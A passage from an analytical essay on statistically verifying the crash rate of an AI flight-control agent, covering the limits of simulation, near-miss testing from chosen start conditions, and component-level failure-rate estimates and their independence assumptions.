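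Even if simulated runs could replace many live tests, they would not replace enough to rule out rare crashes. Testers need about 30,000 engagements without a crash to rule out a crash rate of one in 10,000. If simulated and live results have a correlation of 0.9, 100 live flights combined with simulated runs provide as much evidence as 505 live flights, which is about one-sixtieth of the number needed.

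The betting method has the same limit. Suppose the tester bets against the claim that the agent crashes at a rate of μ per engagement. The largest allowed bet multiplies the money by 1/(1 − μ) after each flight without a crash, so reaching 20 units takes about 3/μ flights, the same as under the zero-failure rule. With a perfect simulator, the tester could know to make that bet from the start, but would still need about 3/μ flights.

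### Near misses and component tests

Advocates of simulation can reply that nobody needs to see a crash to check a simulator's account of crashes. Near misses are far more common. Let the probability of a crash be

P(below 300 m) × P(below 100 m, once below 300) × P(hits the ground, once below 100)

and suppose the simulator puts these at 1/10, 1/10 and 1/100, or one crash in 10,000 engagements. A hundred flights should include about ten descents below 300 metres and one below 100. They can check the first figure roughly, the second barely and the last not at all.

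Testers can do better by choosing where each flight starts. They can tell the agent that the ground is at 3,000 metres, much as Guardrails set an artificial floor, so that a "crash" does no damage. They can then begin 50 flights from positions in which the simulator predicts a crash one time in five. About ten crashes should follow, and if there are none, or 30, the simulator is wrong. This gives real evidence about failures at an affordable price. Engineers would have to correct for the thinner air, which changes how the jet handles, but the physics is well understood.

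The argument assumes that crashes develop from near misses. That is reasonable when the agent pulls up slightly late, since pulling up a little later would cause a crash. The assumption fails when the agent flies safely until some unusual input makes it roll over and dive from 2,000 metres. No near misses precede such a crash, and the testers would not know to start a flight from those conditions unless they had already found the problem in simulation.

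Another option is to test components separately, and DoD accepts laboratory tests for some parts of a simulation. An air force might establish from flight and bench records that GPS drops out in one engagement in 1,000. Simulation might show that the agent then dives at the ground one time in 100, and tests of the runtime safeguard might show that it misses one dive in 50. Multiplying these rates gives one crash from this cause in five million engagements, and each rate can be checked in a few thousand trials or fewer.

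The multiplication assumes that each figure still holds when the other events have happened. If an enemy jams GPS mainly during hard turns at low level, where the agent copes worst, and the agent then dives half the time, the rate rises to one in 100,000. If the safeguard also needs GPS, as Auto GCAS does, it will not act, and the rate rises to one in 2,000. Testers can guard against this by testing the parts together under jamming, which is much less work than flying five million engagements.

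They also have to list every route to a crash, because the total leaves out any route they miss. Engineers have decades of accident records for engines, sensors and control surfaces. A neural network has no separate parts to list, and the records are shortest for crashes that begin with its own choice of manoeuvre.
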